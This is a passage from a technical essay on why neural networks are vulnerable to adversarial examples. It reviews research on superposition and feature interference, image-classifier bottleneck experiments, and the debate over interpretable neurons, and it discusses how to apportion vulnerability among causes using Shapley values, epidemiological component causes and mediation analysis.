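The last term is the interference. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a layer with $m$ dimensions can have at most $m$ such directions. A layer that represents more than $m$ features is in superposition, and some of its features must interfere.

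Interference usually does little harm, because most features are inactive on any one input. Suppose an inactive target feature overlaps 40 others by 0.1 each. If three of these are fully active (an activation of 1), they add 0.3 to the target's readout, which is too little to trigger a neuron with a threshold of 0.35. An attacker who activates all 40 by just 0.1 adds 40 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.4, which is enough. Where an overlap is negative, the attacker lowers the activation instead.

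Small effects add up here as they do in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, with overlaps in place of weights. How much this helps an attacker depends on the budget. If the attacker can change every feature's activation by up to 0.1, including the target's own, the readout can move by 0.5 instead of 0.1. If the budget limits the L2 norm of the combined changes, the overlaps increase the largest possible movement by a factor of only $\sqrt{1 + 40 \times 0.1^2}$, or about 1.18. A real attacker controls pixels, not features, so the harm also depends on whether small pixel changes can activate many features at once.

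### Networks that compress and rebuild their input

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in networks small enough for every feature to be known. Each input value is one feature, which is zero with some probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the input $x$ to $Wx$, which has fewer dimensions, and is trained to rebuild $x$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$.

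When every feature was active on every input, the network kept only as many features as it had dimensions and stored them at right angles. As the features became sparser (more often zero), it stored more of them, and they interfered with one another. Without superposition, the weights linking the inputs to the first reconstructed feature are $(1, 0, 0, 0, \ldots)$, but with superposition they are more like $(1, \varepsilon, -\varepsilon, \varepsilon, \ldots)$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. An attacker can use each additional input with a nonzero weight to change the reconstructed feature.

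Elhage and colleagues attacked these networks with an L2 budget of 10% of the average input length. Gradient-based attacks often failed on very sparse inputs because most ReLUs were off, a form of gradient masking, so the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature directly. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. A shortage of data cannot explain this, because superposition remains the best solution to the task even with unlimited sparse data. But the researchers were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practical networks.

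Gorton and Lewis extended the test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, and varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active, from always to 10% of the time. With Elhage and colleagues' attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. With a one-step gradient attack, vulnerability also rose with superposition, except for a sharp dip where pairs of features shared a dimension and pointed in opposite directions.

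Nobody has explained the dip. Part of the reason may be that each feature in an opposite pair overlaps only one other, and activating that other feature pushes the readout below zero, where the ReLU discards it. However, an attacker could still lower the other feature's input. Gorton and Lewis suggested that some arrangements of features are harder to exploit than others, and found that adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Features per dimension is therefore an incomplete measure of the suspected cause, even in a model where researchers can calculate it exactly.

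Changing how often features are active also changes the inputs on which the networks are tested. Gorton and Lewis argued that this should hide the effect rather than create it, since sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs through which an attack can pass. They partly checked this with adversarial training, which changes superposition without changing the original data. It reduced the number of features per dimension, and the average interference between features was about twice as high in an ordinary network as in a robust one. Elhage and colleagues had seen a similar reduction, but needed training attacks as large as 80% of the input's length to remove superposition completely.

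These experiments do not fully connect superposition to adversarial examples as usually defined. The networks reconstruct their inputs, so "vulnerability" means a larger reconstruction error rather than a wrong label. For practical networks, Gorton and Lewis could only test whether adversarial training changes an indirect measure of superposition, since they had no way to change superposition itself.

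### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) designed a classification task in which the correct answer is always known. Each input contains evidence for $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input into $m$ dimensions, fewer than $k$, and then computes a score for each class. After each attack, the researchers recalculated the correct class. They counted the attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct class.

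Let $W_e$ be the matrix that compresses the input, and $w_c$ the direction along which the network reads the evidence for class $c$. If the attacker changes the input by $\delta$, the score of the target class $t$ rises relative to that of the current class $s$ by $(w_t - w_s) \cdot W_e\delta$. For a fixed L2 length, this is largest when

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

The best attack changes each input value in proportion to the overlap between that value's direction and $w_t - w_s$, even if the value is evidence for a third class.

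Suppose a network represents three classes in two dimensions, with one evidence value per class and the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). The input (0.4, 0.5, 0) belongs to class 2, and the network gives the classes scores of 0.40, 0.50 and −0.07. An attacker raises the evidence for class 3 from 0 to 0.1. The scores become 0.47, 0.43 and 0.03, so the network classifies the input as class 1, although class 2 still has the most evidence. If the third direction were (0.71, 0.71), the same change would raise the first two scores equally and could not reverse their order. Stevinson and colleagues used these two arrangements to show that the amount of compression alone does not determine which attacks work.

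The formula's predicted changes pointed in nearly the same direction as those made by successful PGD attacks. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Adding a ReLU and a bias after the scores left the last two figures unchanged. Attacks that do not use gradients matched the formula less closely, with Square Attack reaching 0.55 in the largest network.

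This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the formula is the gradient of the score difference, which PGD should follow in a linear network with or without superposition. An independent replication in 2026 confirmed this. When the network had enough dimensions for every class, targeted attacks still followed the formula exactly but failed to produce adversarial examples. For 6 classes in 2 dimensions, even random changes that fooled the network had an average similarity of 0.64.

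### Removing the compression

Better evidence comes from experiments that changed the number of dimensions. When $m$ equals $k$, the network can give each class a direction orthogonal to the others, so each score depends only on that class's evidence. Any change that reverses the network's answer then also changes the correct answer. In this case, Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts at any budget they tried. In another test, they kept one class's direction orthogonal to the rest while the others overlapped. Attacks between the overlapping classes did not change the isolated class's inputs.

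They also kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes. The table gives robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.2, with the results of the replication.

| Classes per dimension | Original, 2 dimensions | Replication, 2 dimensions | Original, 5 dimensions | Replication, 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
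| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

Robust accuracy is slightly below 100% in most cases even without compression, perhaps because it also counts inputs that the network got wrong before the attack. Adding classes makes the task harder as well as increasing the compression, but the table allows a rough check on whether the harder task explains the lower robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions and 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions, a difference that the number of classes can't explain. The difference was also large in the replication, at 18.7% and 70.5%.

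The replicators attributed their higher figures for 2 dimensions to longer training (20,000 steps instead of 5,000). They attributed their lower figures for 5 dimensions to a stronger attack, which used random starting points, larger steps and five restarts. Stevinson and colleagues described this attack in their paper, but their released code omitted parts of it. For 10 classes in 5 dimensions, the released code gave a robust accuracy of 97.0%, compared with 70.5% in the replication. Robust accuracy still fell steadily with compression, so the main result held.

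The replication gave weaker support to a secondary conclusion by Stevinson and colleagues, that a network with more dimensions is more robust for the same number of classes per dimension. The 5-dimensional network was less robust than the 2-dimensional one at two classes per dimension, equally robust at three, and more robust only at four.

### Why some attacks transfer

Superposition can also explain why attacks transfer between networks, if the networks arrange their features alike. Rotating all of a network's internal directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged. Two networks that differ only by such a rotation therefore have the same best attacks, even if their weights look unrelated. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by training networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data.

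| How evidence for different classes occurs | Similarity of overlaps, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.18 | 5% |
| In pairs of classes that occur together | 0.47 | 33% |
| In a cycle, where neighbouring classes often occur together | 0.92 | 98% |

The replication found the same trend, though its size differed for the paired and cyclic data. All of these networks had superposition, but attacks transferred reliably only when correlations in the data pushed the networks towards the same arrangement. Explaining transfer therefore still requires the data, and superposition offers a mechanism by which shared data could lead to shared weaknesses. Random weights alone cannot provide such a mechanism.

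It is less settled how correlations between features affect their arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues proposed that features which often occur together move to right angles to each other, so that they interfere less. In the replication, this happened when there were enough dimensions, but with few dimensions such features tilted towards each other and eventually shared one direction. Elhage and colleagues had reported the same pattern in 2022.

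### Image classifiers with and without a bottleneck

Researchers don't know all the features that a practical image classifier represents. Stevinson and colleagues therefore studied only the last step, where the network computes a score for each class along a known direction. They trained vision transformers and other networks on four image datasets, inserting a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the class scores. With 10 classes, the bottleneck was 2 to 10 dimensions wide.

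For successful attacks, the overlap between each class direction and $w_t - w_s$ correlated with how far the pixel changes pushed that class's score, excluding the original and target classes. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.89 at a width of 2 to 0.81, 0.59 and 0.16 at widths of 3, 5 and 10. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 at a width of 20 to 0.34 at 100.

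Part of the decline in correlation in wider layers would occur however the attack worked, because an attack in a plane has fewer directions in which to move. If the class directions in the plane are evenly spread, even a random movement towards the target's side of the boundary gives an average correlation of about 0.64. The observed 0.89 is clearly higher.

The correlation describes the form of successful attacks, not how easily they succeed. Stevinson and colleagues did report the CIFAR-10 transformers' accuracy under attack, at an L-infinity budget of 2/255, to show that vulnerability was not just a result of reduced capacity.

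| Bottleneck width | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correctly classified images that the attack fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 84% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 85% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 85% |

They pointed out that as the bottleneck narrowed, accuracy on images with blur, noise and other common corruptions fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, along with ordinary accuracy, while accuracy under attack hardly changed. Widening the bottleneck reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, yet the attack fooled at least as large a share of correctly classified images. This is evidence against overlap as a major cause of these networks' vulnerability. Most attacks succeeded at every width, however, so a smaller attack budget might reveal a difference. Features in earlier layers could also still overlap, because the experiment changed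 only the last layer.

Networks can develop a similar restriction without an inserted bottleneck. When Stevinson and colleagues increased the penalty on large weights in a CIFAR-10 transformer, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in its final activations fell from 29 to 6, out of 384. The correlation between class overlaps and attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggested that this common form of regularisation may create vulnerability, but they did not report robust accuracy for these networks. In other settings, such as Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers, a weight penalty has made models harder to attack.

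The explanation of transfer also becomes less certain for very accurate networks. Transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged their class directions in similar ways, such as putting cats near dogs. But when training started from a network already trained on millions of other images, accuracy approached 100%, the classes were about equally spaced, and their order varied randomly between runs. If attacks transfer between such networks, shared overlaps between classes cannot be the reason.

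### Why superposition is sufficient but not necessary

In the evidence-counting task, the network is vulnerable only with compression, so superposition is a sufficient cause in that setting. Stevinson and colleagues did not claim that it is a necessary one, and the linear digit classifier shows that it is not, since that classifier is vulnerable without any hidden layer. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and they suggested that superposition may be the main cause of vulnerability where a network is short of capacity and matter less elsewhere.

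Superposition and brittle patterns in the data can also act together. In the three-class example, the best attack from class 2 to class 1 changes the evidence in the proportions (1, −1, 1.41). It adds real evidence for class 1, removes real evidence for class 2, and uses the interference from class 3. A new network trained on many such altered inputs, with the target class as the label, could learn from the real evidence and then classify unaltered inputs correctly. This would fit the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. If the attacks used only interference, the new network would learn nothing useful from them unless it had the same overlaps as the original.

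Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's brittleness to the data, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions of other features that matter for the decision. Deciding between these views would require changing the overlaps while keeping the features the same, which researchers have done only in toy models.

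### Neurons and directions

How far toy-model results apply to practical networks depends on how much superposition those networks contain. Many classifiers have some in their last layer, because it has more classes than dimensions. ResNet-18, a common image network, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions, so the class directions can't all be at right angles to each other. But the overlaps could be small. If 1,000 directions are spread as evenly as possible in 512 dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 0.03. Counting classes and dimensions also doesn't show that an attacker can exploit the overlap with small changes to pixels.

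Claims about superposition may concern individual neurons or directions in a layer's activations, and evidence about one is not enough to decide claims about the other. Each neuron corresponds to one axis of the activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each neuron responds to both features, but the features do not interfere because their directions are at right angles.

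A transformer can also have superposition in its residual stream, the running sum to which each block adds its output, without having it in its neurons. In Stevinson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 transformer, the fully connected part of each block has 1,536 neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 384 dimensions. Even if every neuron stood for exactly one concept, the directions in which they write would have to overlap. Linsefors (2026) takes roughly this position about large transformers in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects this kind of compression in the residual stream, where the need for it is greater, but not among the neurons, where it would cause too much interference.

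### The dispute over clean neurons

Several studies in 2026 concluded that neurons mix unrelated features much less than researchers had thought. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the best-known evidence for superposition had been misread. Cammarata had helped find that evidence in 2019 in InceptionV1, an image network. A feature for cars seemed to be stored across unrelated dog neurons for later use. On re-examination, Cammarata found that no later neuron used that combination of dog neurons.

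After ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture, with no change in its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated ones. This conflicts with a direct extrapolation from the toy models, in which a shortage of dimensions makes unrelated features overlap. However, the features in those models are independent, so there is no broader concept for the network to represent instead.

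Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both which inputs activate neurons and what those neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once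 about 1% of the time or less.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that explains how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. Using features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time, did not make the set smaller. The researchers needed about 100 times as many units when they replaced neurons with the coordinates of the blocks' outputs to the residual stream. This fits the idea that neurons are natural units of a network and the axes of the residual stream are not, but it does not measure how much the directions in that stream overlap.

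### What clean neurons would mean for vulnerability

None of these studies tested adversarial robustness. Most of their evidence comes from language models, whereas nearly all the evidence about adversarial examples comes from image classifiers. If neurons mix unrelated features as little as the studies suggest, that mixing is less likely to explain adversarial vulnerability. But overlap between directions in the residual stream, or between related concepts, could still cause interference. In Stevinson and colleagues' image classifiers, the overlapping classes were often similar, such as cats and dogs.

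The studies also concentrate on strong activations, whereas an interference attack relies on many weak ones. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, which left 7.8%, raised the loss on ordinary text by only 2.9%. The share that must be kept varies between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that keeping the loss within the same limit requires 21.5% of the neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model and 37.9% in the smallest.

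Weak activations may matter little on ordinary inputs because their effects mostly cancel or fall below a threshold. An attacker chooses the input so that they add up, as with the 40 features that each contributed only 0.01 to the target. So although removing weak activations has little effect on ordinary text, they could still be harmful under attack. Repeating the removal on attacked inputs would test this, provided the attack accounted for the removal, since the removal could also mask gradients.

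Gorton and Lewis propose that adversarial changes look like noise because an attack activates many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. But if directions as well as neurons mostly group related concepts, attacks on ordinary networks should look more like the target class than they do.

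## What it means for one cause to contribute more than another

Linear responses, brittle patterns, wrong labels and overlapping features can each make a network vulnerable. Asking which contributes most can mean asking why networks are vulnerable at all, why one network is more vulnerable than another, or why a particular attack succeeds.

### Three questions about vulnerability

A cause that every network shares can be essential to vulnerability and still explain none of the differences in vulnerability between networks. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate this with yellow shanks, a trait that some strains of fowl develop when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow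 corn and others white corn, and concludes that the trait comes from the diet. The trait requires both the genes and the corn, but each farmer notices only the cause that varies on the farm.

Researchers can misjudge how much a cause matters if they generalize from one set of networks. Every CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench takes 3,072 input values, so the number of dimensions cannot explain any difference in their robust accuracy. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks in the same way on images of different sizes, and the number of dimensions did explain the differences in robustness between those networks. Neither comparison shows how much dimension matters in general.

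A condition is a cause of a particular attack's success if the attack would have failed without it. Rothman and Greenland similarly define a cause of a single case of disease as a condition without which the case would not have occurred when it did, with other conditions fixed. Several conditions usually meet this definition. For example, an attack that changes a network's label from "cat" to "dog" may need both a faint texture in the image and a network that responds strongly to it, in which case both are causes of the error.

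A single event cannot be divided into shares among such joint causes. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) illustrated this with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks measures his contribution. But when one man only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick cannot show how much of the wall is due to each. Lewontin distinguished this problem from sorting cases by cause, which is possible when each case has only one of several alternative causes.

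### Defining a contribution

The contribution of a cause is the change in a stated measure of vulnerability when someone removes the cause and holds stated other conditions fixed. If $M$ measures robustness and $z$ stands for the other conditions, the contribution of cause A is

$$C_A = M(\text{A removed}, z) - M(\text{A present}, z)$$

To give this number a meaning, a researcher must specify four things:

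- **The measure.** Robust accuracy and the average distance to the nearest error can rank causes differently.
- **The perturbation budget.** Robust accuracy depends on it, and so may the ranking.
- **The comparison state.** Nobody can remove the dimensions of an image altogether, but an experimenter can compare images 256 pixels wide with images 32 pixels wide.
- **The background conditions.** These include the other suspected causes, the network's size and its accuracy on unaltered images.

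Background conditions are often the hardest to control. When Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the bottleneck in their CIFAR-10 transformers from 10 dimensions to 2, the class directions overlapped more, but ordinary accuracy also fell sharply. Their ResNet-50 networks allow a cleaner comparison because the same narrowing raised the average overlap from 0.12 to 0.60, while accuracy fell only from 97.2% to 94.5%. However, they did not report robust accuracy for these networks.

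### When removing one weakness exposes another

Suppose a network has two weaknesses. An attacker can exploit weakness A with a change of 2/255 to each pixel value, and weakness B with a change of 3/255. If engineers remove both, the smallest successful change is 8/255. For simplicity, these distances are the same for every image, and an attack uses only one weakness at a time. All distances and budgets in the table are in units of 1/255.

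| Weaknesses removed | Smallest successful change | Robust accuracy, budget 2.5 | Robust accuracy, budget 4 | Robust accuracy, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A | 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A and B | 8 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Removing A alone gains 1, because the attacker switches to B. Removing B alone gains nothing, because the attacker was already using A. Removing both gains 6. An experimenter who tested only B would conclude that it was harmless, but removing B after A gains 5.

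The conclusion also depends on the budget. At a budget of 2.5, A seems to be the only cause. At 4, removing either weakness alone does not help. At 8, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, the four networks look the same.

A weakness's contribution also depends on the starting point. If engineers start with the robust network and introduce one weakness, A reduces the distance by 6 and B reduces it by 5. A therefore contributes 6 when B is absent and 1 when B is present.

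This makes experiments that find no effect harder to interpret. In Stevinson and colleagues' transformers, reducing the overlap between class directions hardly changed accuracy under attack. The overlap may contribute nothing, or attackers may have another weakness that is easier to exploit. To tell which, an experimenter would have to remove the easier weakness and then reduce the overlap again.

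Real attacks can also combine weaknesses. In the three-class example of superposition, the best attack used real evidence and interference in the same perturbation. If A and B involved different pixels and their effects on the score added up, an attacker using both at once would need a change of only 1.2. Removing B alone would then raise the required change by 0.8, so removing one weakness at a time would at least show that both exist.

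### Averaging over the order of removal

Shapley averaging, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, gives each weakness a single number. It considers every order in which engineers could remove the weaknesses. If they remove A first, A gains 1 and B then gains 5. If they remove B first, B gains 0 and A then gains 6. The averages are

$$\text{A: } \frac{1+6}{2} = 3.5 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{5+0}{2} = 2.5$$

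These shares always add up to the total gain, here 6. A's share is the average of the gain from removing A while B is still present and the gain from removing A after B is gone. This average differs from the gain from removing only A from the actual network, which is 1.

Networks with very different structures can have the same shares. The table compares the original example with two others that start and end at the same distances.

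| How the causes are related | None removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Shapley shares of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative weaknesses | 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 3.5 and 2.5 |
| Independent effects | 2 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 8 | 3.5 and 2.5 |
| Links in one chain | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 and 3 |

The shares alone are a poor guide to what to fix. Fixing only A would gain 3.5 if the effects were independent but only 1 if the weaknesses were alternatives. In a chain, fixing either weakness would gain the full 6, although each has a share of only 3.

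The shares also depend on how researchers divide up the causes. Suppose they discover that B is really two separate weaknesses, both exploitable at a distance of 3. The network is the same as before, but A's share falls from 3.5 to 2.67 while the share of B's two parts together rises from 2.5 to 3.33, so B now contributes more than A. Research on adversarial examples involves similar choices, such as whether to count tilted boundaries and brittle patterns as two causes or as two descriptions of one.

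Calculating the shares also requires a measurement for every combination of causes. Six causes that can each be present or absent have 64 combinations.

### Why shares can exceed 100%

Epidemiologists have long known that the shares of different causes need not add up to 100%. According to the primer *Educational note*, Rothman introduced a model in 1976 in which several component causes act together to produce a disease. Each component can be part of more than one such combination. Rothman and Greenland illustrate the consequences with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years:

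| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

If the differences are causal, people who smoke and drink would have a rate of 3 instead of 12 without smoking, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. Without alcohol, the rate would be 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. The shares add up to 142% because some cases required both causes and count towards each. With more component causes, the sum has no upper limit.

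Subtracting one cause's contribution from 100% therefore doesn't give the contribution of the others. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute from the 1970s in which scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that occupational exposures cause as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet and alcohol and objected that much less than 40% was left. The objection fails because one case can have both an occupational and a dietary cause. Similarly, if cleaning the training data removed 80% of a network's vulnerability, superposition could still contribute far more than 20%.

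Shares can also add up to less than 100%. In the example with A and B, removing one weakness alone achieves one-sixth of the total gain, and removing the other alone achieves none. The sum is low because either weakness is enough for an attack, whereas the cancer shares overlap because some cases need both causes.

Whether two causes interact can depend on the scale. In the cancer figures, smoking multiplies the rate by 4, alcohol by 3, and both together by 12, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. On a difference scale, smoking adds 3 cases to a baseline of 1 and alcohol adds 2, which predicts a rate of 6 for people who do both, half the actual figure. Robustness researchers also choose a scale when they report distances, ratios of distances or percentages of images.

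### Differences between networks

A researcher might instead collect many networks and calculate how much of the variation in their robustness each property explains. Lewontin's essay mainly criticized this technique, the analysis of variance, which geneticists used to divide the variation in a trait between genes and environment. He argued that the result describes only the population studied, because the apparent effect of either one depends on how the other is distributed in that population.

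In the example with A and B, how much of the variance in distance each cause explains depends heavily on which networks are in the collection. With equal numbers of all four networks, A explains about half of the variance, B explains a quarter, and their interaction explains the remaining quarter. If every network still has B, A explains all of the variance. If every network still has A, all the distances are 2, so there is no variance to explain.

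Lewontin also pointed out that holding one cause fixed can increase the total variance. The variance in the mixed collection is 6.19. If engineers remove A from every network, the distances are 3 and 8, and the variance rises to 6.25.

In real networks, too, the variance that image size explains depends on how many networks in the collection had adversarial training, because this training weakened the effect of image size in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments. Rothman and Greenland make the same point about disease, where the strength of one cause depends on how common the causes it acts with are. If every laboratory adopted adversarial training, image size would contribute less, even though its effect on networks trained without it would be the same.

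Lewontin recommended studying the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. Variance shares describe the causes reliably only when the effects of genes and environment add together, and he saw no reason to assume that they usually do. Northcott later extended the critique, arguing that analysis of variance is poorly suited to measuring the strength of causes.

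### Causes that act through other causes

It makes little sense to rank a cause against its own effect. In the chain that Stevinson and colleagues propose, correlations in the data shape the arrangement of features, which determines the interference. If the correlations act only through the arrangement, breaking either link could remove the same vulnerability, so neither the data nor superposition could be said to contribute more.

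Mediation analysis handles such chains by splitting the effect of an earlier cause into the part that passes through an intermediate cause and the part that does not. Suppose cleaning a dataset also reduces the overlaps between features, and an experimenter can set the data and the overlaps separately. The table shows invented figures for robust accuracy.

| | Original overlaps | Overlaps that result from cleaned data |
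|---|---|---|
| Original data | 20% | 50% |
| Cleaned data | 35% | 70% |

The total effect of cleaning the data is 50 percentage points, from 20% to 70%. Cleaning the data while keeping the original overlaps gains 15 points, which is the direct effect. Letting the overlaps change as well gains the other 35, which is the indirect effect. Someone who treated the two causes as competing might credit the data with 50 points and the overlaps with the 30 they gain on the original data, for a total of 80 points when the improvement was only 50.

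This split also depends on which is changed first. If the overlaps change first, they account for 30 points and the data for 20. The experimenter must also control anything that affects both the overlaps and robustness, such as network size. In practical networks, nobody knows how to set the overlaps independently of everything else, so Gorton and Lewis could not quantify the relative contribution of superposition.

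Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, studied part of such a chain in toy networks of the same design as Gorton and Lewis's. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong and 70 were weak, and the strong features' values were 30 times as large as the weak ones'. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary networks kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. Elimadi concluded that adversarial training reduces superposition by making networks discard non-robust features.

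The set-up makes this result likely. The attacks were about five to eight times as large as a typical weak feature's activation, so they could easily erase or imitate such a feature, and weak features contributed little to the reconstruction objective. The experiment also measured superposition rather than vulnerability, so it doesn't show whether discarding weak features makes a network robust because superposition falls or because an attacker can no longer exploit those features. After the change, the networks still represented 30 features in 20 dimensions.

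Adversarial training may also increase robustness by means other than changing the amount of superposition, since Gorton and Lewis's adversarially trained networks were often more robust than that amount predicts. If the extra robustness comes from how the features are arranged, it still depends on superposition, but on an aspect of it that Gorton and Lewis did not measure.

One change to training can also raise vulnerability through one mechanism and lower it through another. A layer's weights stretch its input by different factors in different directions, and the sum of the squared factors measures the overall size of the weights. If 100 directions each have a factor of 1, the sum is 100. Four directions with a factor of 5 give the same sum, but an attacker who pushes along one of them gets five times the effect. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey,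 Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) found that networks whose weights are concentrated in a few directions are easier to attack. Its bound on a network's sensitivity separates this concentration from the overall size of the weights.

A penalty on large weights could change both how concentrated the weights are and how large the factors are. If it concentrated the weights in four directions but also made every factor ten times smaller, the largest factor would be 0.5, and the layer would be less sensitive than before. This may help explain why weight penalties protected Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers but may have the opposite effect in transformers. Measuring only the total effect would not separate the two changes.

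### Varying two causes together

To find out whether two causes interact, an experimenter has to vary both. A full-factorial experiment tests every combination of the factors' levels, as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of how instructions affect language models, explains. Two causes that can each be present or absent require four groups of networks. The study defines the interaction as the actual result of the full combination minus the result that the separate effects predict. For the example with A and B, this gives

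$$I = 8 - (2 + 1 + 0) = 5$$

Most of the total gain of 6 therefore comes from removing the weaknesses together. Statisticians often report the average effect of each factor across the levels of the other, which here is 3.5 for A and 2.5 for B. With two causes, these averages equal the Shapley shares, and neither measure shows how much of the gain depends on removing both weaknesses, so a report should include the results for all four groups.

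An experiment on brittle patterns and superposition could have these steps:

1. Add a faint texture to every training image, weak enough for an attacker to reverse within the budget. In one version of the dataset the texture matches the label, and in the other it is random. The two versions then differ in whether the texture is predictive, not in whether it is there.
2. Train networks with the same architecture and width on each version. For half of them, add a penalty on overlaps between feature directions. For the others, add a control penalty that restricts the weights about as much without targeting overlaps.
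3. Check that networks use the texture only when it is predictive, that overlaps fall only under the intended penalty, and that the overall size of the weights is similar in all four groups.
4. Repeat the training from several random starting points, to distinguish an interaction from ordinary variation between runs.
5. Attack each network with methods adapted to its training, so that masked gradients do not look like robustness. Record the smallest successful change for each image that networks in all four groups classify correctly.

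Step 2 is the hardest because researchers can measure overlaps between class directions but do not know all the features in earlier layers. The photographs also contain their own brittle patterns, so the experiment would measure only the contribution of the added texture.

Many comparisons vary only one factor at a time. *RobustART* (2021), an ImageNet benchmark, compares different architectures with the same training, and different training techniques with the same architecture. This helps isolate each factor, but separate comparisons like these cannot show whether a technique helps one architecture more than another. When an experiment changes the task, using the same images for each task is a useful control, because differences in the images then cannot explain a difference in results. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) does this for digit and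 object recognition, using three architectures.

Some experiments cross two factors. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues varied image size and adversarial training together and found a clear interaction. Gorton and Lewis crossed 30 levels of sparsity with ordinary and adversarial training in toy networks. Barsbey and colleagues report that the harm from concentrated weights persists under adversarial training. In all three cases, one factor was adversarial training, which is a defence that changes many things at once, not a single suspected cause.

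Stevinson and colleagues came closer in their evidence-counting task, where they tested every combination of four class-to-dimension ratios and two layer widths. Their figures show an interaction between ratio and width. Widening the layer from 2 to 5 dimensions lowered robust accuracy by 6.7 percentage points at one class per dimension but raised it by 28.0 points at three. In the replication, too, widening the layer helped only at high ratios.

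At the same ratio, the wider network also had to distinguish more classes, so some of the apparent effect of width may come from the harder task. None of these experiments varies brittle patterns and superposition independently in a practical image classifier.

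## Sorting individual adversarial examples by cause

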